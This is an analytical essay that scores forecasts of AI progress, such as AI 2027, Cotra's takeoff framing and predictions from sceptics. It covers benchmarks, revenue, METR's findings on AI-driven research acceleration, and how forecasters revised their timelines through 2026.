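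Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who now expect AGI within a few years also expect it to change the physical world very slowly. To make the disagreement clear, she proposes measuring takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace over the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace the fields would make in each calendar year.

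On the fast view, software improves itself for some months and the resulting AI then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On the slow view, AI must also automate factories, power plants and the rest of its own supply chain, so the change takes years. Cotra thinks most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival expect no takeoff at all, with AI making research modestly faster or just keeping it from slowing down. The differences matter a great deal for policy, because a country whose six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons could impose its will on everyone else.

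### Observations that would tell the positions apart

The strength of the software loop is the easiest part to measure, if AI companies cooperate. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With a few years of these figures, anyone could calculate whether research effort is yielding more progress or less, and whether extra chips explain the speed-up at Anthropic.

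A company that ran short of chips would provide a cleaner test. If its algorithms kept improving faster while its computing power for experiments stayed flat, that would count against the moderate bottleneck view. If the speed-up levelled off at a few times the old pace even as its AI researchers got better, that would support Davidson's doubts about chips.

Testers could check whether skill spreads beyond AI research by tracking how each new generation of models performs on jobs that its developer had not trained it for and that experts have to judge by hand. Tadepalli's doubters expect those scores to fall further behind scores in coding and mathematics. Their main objection would no longer hold if a system that had automated most of AI research also began to improve rapidly at such jobs.

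Physical technology will take longer to show which view is right. On the slow view, robots and automated factories spread before AI can do all of science, so it would be evidence against this view if AI did nearly all AI research while factories looked much as they do now. The fast view predicts that combination until shortly before a sudden, widespread change, so an uneventful year in batteries or drug approvals is no evidence against it.

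## How the forecasts and the sceptics have scored so far

*AI 2027* places the arrival of superintelligence in December 2027, so nobody can score that prediction yet. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also made dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue, chips and politics. Many of those dates have passed, as have some that sceptics set.

### Turning a scenario into a pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade the scenario by its pace. A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long. For a single measure, this amounts to

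pace = months the scenario took to reach the present level / months that have really passed

The scenario has AI companies valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so progress was about a third as fast as predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

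Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure of 65% depends on how they combined such results. They averaged within categories first and then across them, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. This gave 58% to 66%. Counting all the predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The score for time horizons depends on which prediction progress is compared with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty curve that the group had published in its graph.

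The uplift score was only 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Uplift reached roughly the level they had originally assumed for early 2025 by late 2025. The AI Futures Project thinks the grade is arguably too harsh, since uplift grew during the year. But a wrong starting point is still a forecasting error, and it delays everything in the forecast that depends on it.

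In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the rise from the earlier 65% may be because they stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power.

A pace is easy to convert into a date. The scenario has coding fully automated around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75% of the pace, that takes

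21 / 0.75 = 28 months

This gives August 2027, in line with the group's estimate of mid-2027 for the automated coder (AC). At 60%, the date is early 2028. The conversion assumes a constant pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted in February. They expected growth in chips and staff to slow, which moved the scenario's takeoff (from coding automation to superintelligence) to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

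### Predictions about politics and the public

Most of the scenario's descriptions of AI in 2025 were accurate. Some personal assistants could order food or book trips but attracted few users, while coding agents began to change how programmers worked. An outside review from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put events only about a month behind the scenario.

The predictions about companies and governments did worse. The leading company was supposed to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 the lead among American companies looked more like zero to two months. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026, but by August there was no sign that it had. Lifland and colleagues were furthest off about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they suspect it was a poor measure.

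*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would reason in notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Forecasters can often predict capabilities by extending a trend, but they rarely have a comparable trend for what a government will do. The lack of such a trend matters more for forecasts of AI's effect on the world than for forecasts of automated research.

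Another forecast of AGI by 2027, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, also has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its major predictions: three are on track, two are open, two are too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, is clearly wrong. The scorecard also lists what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the grading criteria later.

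### Behind on average, ahead on one measure

In November, Lifland and colleagues reported that AI's acceleration of Anthropic's overall progress was five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with the August figure, a pace of 70% to 90%, because that figure averages many measures of progress since April 2025, while the November result covers only one.

By November 2026, 19 months had passed since publication. A measure running at 75% of the scenario's pace would have reached the level predicted for about month 14, so it would be nearly five months behind. AI-driven acceleration had reached the level predicted for month 24:

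24 / 19 ≈ 1.26

Adding one score of 126% to a dozen others would barely change the average.

However, the August grading included uplift, which is closely related to AI-driven acceleration, and uplift was far behind schedule. AI's contribution probably grew between August and November, but much of the change came from better information. The forecasters relied on surveys and their own judgement in August, but had METR's assessment in November. If METR's estimate is too high, as Tadepalli argues, the five-month lead could disappear.

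Someone who expects an intelligence explosion should give this measure more weight than revenue or valuations, because the explosion depends on AI speeding up research. But that speedup is much harder to measure than revenue.

### How the medians moved

The headline dates have moved in both directions since April 2025, but they refer to different milestones. This table keeps them apart:

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
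|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (TED-AI) | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI (TED-AI) | January 2026 | December 2030 | start of 2035 |
| AGI (TED-AI) | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Automated coder | December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | |
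| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | during 2027 | during 2027 |

Other forecasters also became more cautious in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, which was evidence for longer timelines. But six months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, which weakened that evidence.

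Part of the later shortening may come from a change in what was being forecast. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecasts should allow for deliberate slowdowns, and some of its forecasters assumed they should not. Since then, all its forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who had previously allowed for regulation would now give an earlier date even if none of their other assumptions had changed.

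### Learning, or a forecast that cannot fail?

Kokotajlo revises his forecasts for the automated coder every few months, which can make them seem impossible to prove wrong. One sign of trouble would be a date that always stayed three years away, but his median has moved closer. It was about four years away in December 2025, a little over two years away in April and 15 months away in August.

The direction of the revisions is another check. A forecaster who expects to revise to an earlier date should do so now. The group lengthened its timelines during 2025 and shortened them in 2026, so a reader could not have predicted the direction from its past behaviour. Honest learning should produce this pattern, but people who follow the mood around them could produce it too.

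Anyone can still grade the April 2025 medians, even though the forecasters have since revised them. Kokotajlo's August forecast leaves only a 10% chance that the automated coder arrives after April 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then and nobody has slowed AI down, the forecast will have done badly. Lifland's 80% range runs to October 2070, so a late arrival can hardly count against that forecast within most readers' working lives. Lifland can still do badly if the coder arrives very soon, or if the forecasts for earlier milestones turn out wrong.

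The group's August models had given very low odds to the speed-up that METR's report implied. One such surprise could be bad luck, but several would mean the ranges are too narrow. Judgement has sometimes done better than the models. In August 2026, Lifland thought the 2030 date for the superhuman coder, which was chosen by judgement, looked more accurate than the model's earlier date.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

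Cotra's prediction for 2026 is useful because she published a range and then explained what went wrong. Extending METR's long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon would give somewhat under 20 hours by December. The recent trend looked faster, so Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra called her earlier guess much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. She also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, although they were unusually well specified.

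Cotra's January median was too low, but not absurdly so: the November figure of about 40 hours is 1.7 times as high. Her March guess would be too high by a factor of at least 2.5. At METR's latest growth rate, the horizon would be around 50 hours by the end of December. Cotra may have overcorrected in March, though the measurements are too rough to be sure.

Most people who made numerical forecasts erred in the same direction as Cotra did in January. Todd compared forecasts from a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public with what happened:

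| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

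Todd's only overly optimistic forecast was for frontier revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. He gives two reasons for his other errors. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast between the fast and slow trends. Second, he misread low benchmark scores. When scores follow an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a tiny score may be close to rapid gains.

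AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic in Todd's comparison. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, so the forecasts were too cautious mainly about what models could do in tests.

### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics' predictions should be scored the same way, by comparing them with events and leaving open any whose dates have not passed. Ruthenis (2025) argued in *A Bear Case*, published a month before *AI 2027*, that language models were approaching a plateau. The post predicted that the models would become useful tools but not replace people across broad jobs, and that someone would probably find a different route to transformative AI in the 2030s.

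That central claim is still open, because language models have not reached AGI and the 2030s haven't begun. The post also predicted that models would not generalise much beyond work that is easy to check. Although "much" is vague, this prediction has held up fairly well, given METR's trouble with AI-designed tests and the research papers that human reviewers rejected.

The claims about agents have done badly. *A Bear Case* cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet as consistent with its expectations, and someone in the discussion below the post predicted that further training would lengthen agents' horizons only slightly. That model had a 50% horizon of one hour, and by November 2026 agents had reached about 40 hours. The claim that hype would consistently outpace capabilities is too vague for a single score. It fails when tested against the forecasts Todd collected, but OpenAI's records of real work partly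 support it.

Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, took a more testable approach. Newman defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, and thought it very unlikely before the end of 2028 even on a fast path. If the world were on that path, many of the following signs should appear in 2025 and nearly all of them in 2026:

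| Sign of a fast path | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman results in hard mathematics | 94% on FrontierMath, and a Millennium Prize problem solved | Met |
| Similar progress where answers aren't clearly right or wrong | METR found none of the AI-designed tests useful | Not met |
| Widely used agents that work for hours | Common in programming | Partly met |
| People handing over ever longer real tasks | OpenAI's agents ran 3.1 workdays per day of human work | Met in AI companies |
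| AI that adapts to a job like a new employee | None of six models met Epoch AI's standard for staff | Not met |
| A larger model with a broad leap in ability, preferably in 2025 | Probably no training run in 2025 much larger than GPT-4.5's | Missed the preferred date |
| Rapidly growing investment in data centres | Computing power in 2025 grew about as fast as *AI 2027* predicted | Probably met |
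| A major breakthrough each year, ideally in continuous learning | Models still lack basic learning abilities | Not clearly met |
| Fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery | Newman set no threshold | Too vague |

The evidence on learning comes from Patel (2026), a supporter of short timelines. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel agrees with critics that current models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities, and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

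By Newman's rule, AGI looks unlikely in the next year or two because several signs are missing. But Newman's slow scenario has done worse. It has agents remaining a disappointment past 2030 and models having particular trouble getting past problems that take people a few hours. Newman also thought the most important sign would be how much AI was speeding up AI research, and doubted that outsiders could see it, but METR's assessment gave them a partial view.

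The least cautious sceptical claims have fared worst. The AI critic Gary Marcus called a July 2025 forecast of progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy", but the kind of progress Schmidt predicted followed. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry, described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. That prediction clearly failed, but it was about a business, so it is only weak evidence against the arguments of sceptics who focus on what AI can do.

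Another post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, makes a prediction that readers can check in three years. It also called progress "pretty slow and incremental", on the grounds that the improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to o3-mini were only moderate. That description was debatable for progress up to then and wrong for 2026. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that the dramatic events of *AI 2027* will not happen by the end of 2027. When the post appeared, Kokotajlo replied that the scenario's authors also had timelines longer than 2027, and asked for the sceptic's own median date. Without that date, the absence of those events by the end of 2027 would not show whose forecast was better.

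### Who moved in November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic changed several prominent people's views within two weeks. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies don't slow down. By that estimate, superintelligence still probably won't arrive by November 2027. But Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and had recently joined OpenAI's board, said the once hypothetical danger was now severe even over the next six to 12 months. Patel had already shortened his timeline to 2030 at the latest. The mathematician Olle Häggström then wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that enormous changes might come within months.

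Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, remained sceptical after AI's most famous result up to that point. Kruer argues that such a theorem is the best possible case for AI, because mathematicians have spent decades checking the problem statement and a computer can check the proof. Most work has no such specification, and writing one can take more work than doing the job. In chip design, a typical processor project reportedly has about three specification and testing engineers for every designer. Kruer also points out that software companies still hire weak programmers who would score far below the models on benchmarks. The specification argument explains well why mathematics came first, but it lets a sceptic discount almost any success in mathematics. The hiring claim is easier to test. If companies stopped hiring such programmers because agents had replaced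 them, that would count against Kruer.

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, also remained much more cautious than Kokotajlo. In a discussion on 27 November that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself through software alone within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, much sooner than the "several decades" Epoch AI once attributed to him. He may have shortened his timeline too, though the definitions may differ.

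Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the November revisions were late corrections. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months, so METR's finding should not have come as a shock. Suppose that in October someone gave a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 20% chance, thought METR had a 70% chance of finding a large speed-up, and planned to move to 50% if it did. Those numbers are inconsistent:

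0.7 × 50% = 35%

The forecast should already have been at 35%, even if a disappointing report would have reduced it to zero. Mowshowitz also worries that some people have now gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%.

People may also revise more readily on signs of fast progress than on signs of slow progress. The AI Futures Project did not publish later dates in response to the rejected research papers of July 2026 or Epoch AI's disappointing test in October, but Kokotajlo moved his median for automated research about a year earlier after one METR report. This doesn't prove bias, because METR's report was more direct evidence about acceleration inside a leading company. The AI Futures Project had also postponed its AGI medians by years in 2025, when progress disappointed it. Tadepalli first accepted METR's findings and then argued against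 them within the month, so at least one person revised in both directions.

Erdil and Kokotajlo ended their discussion with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Their disagreement about an intelligence explosion before 2029 will be harder to settle. If Erdil gives it a 20% chance and Kokotajlo gives it 50%, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by a factor of 2.5, but the absence of one would favour Erdil's by a factor of only 1.6.
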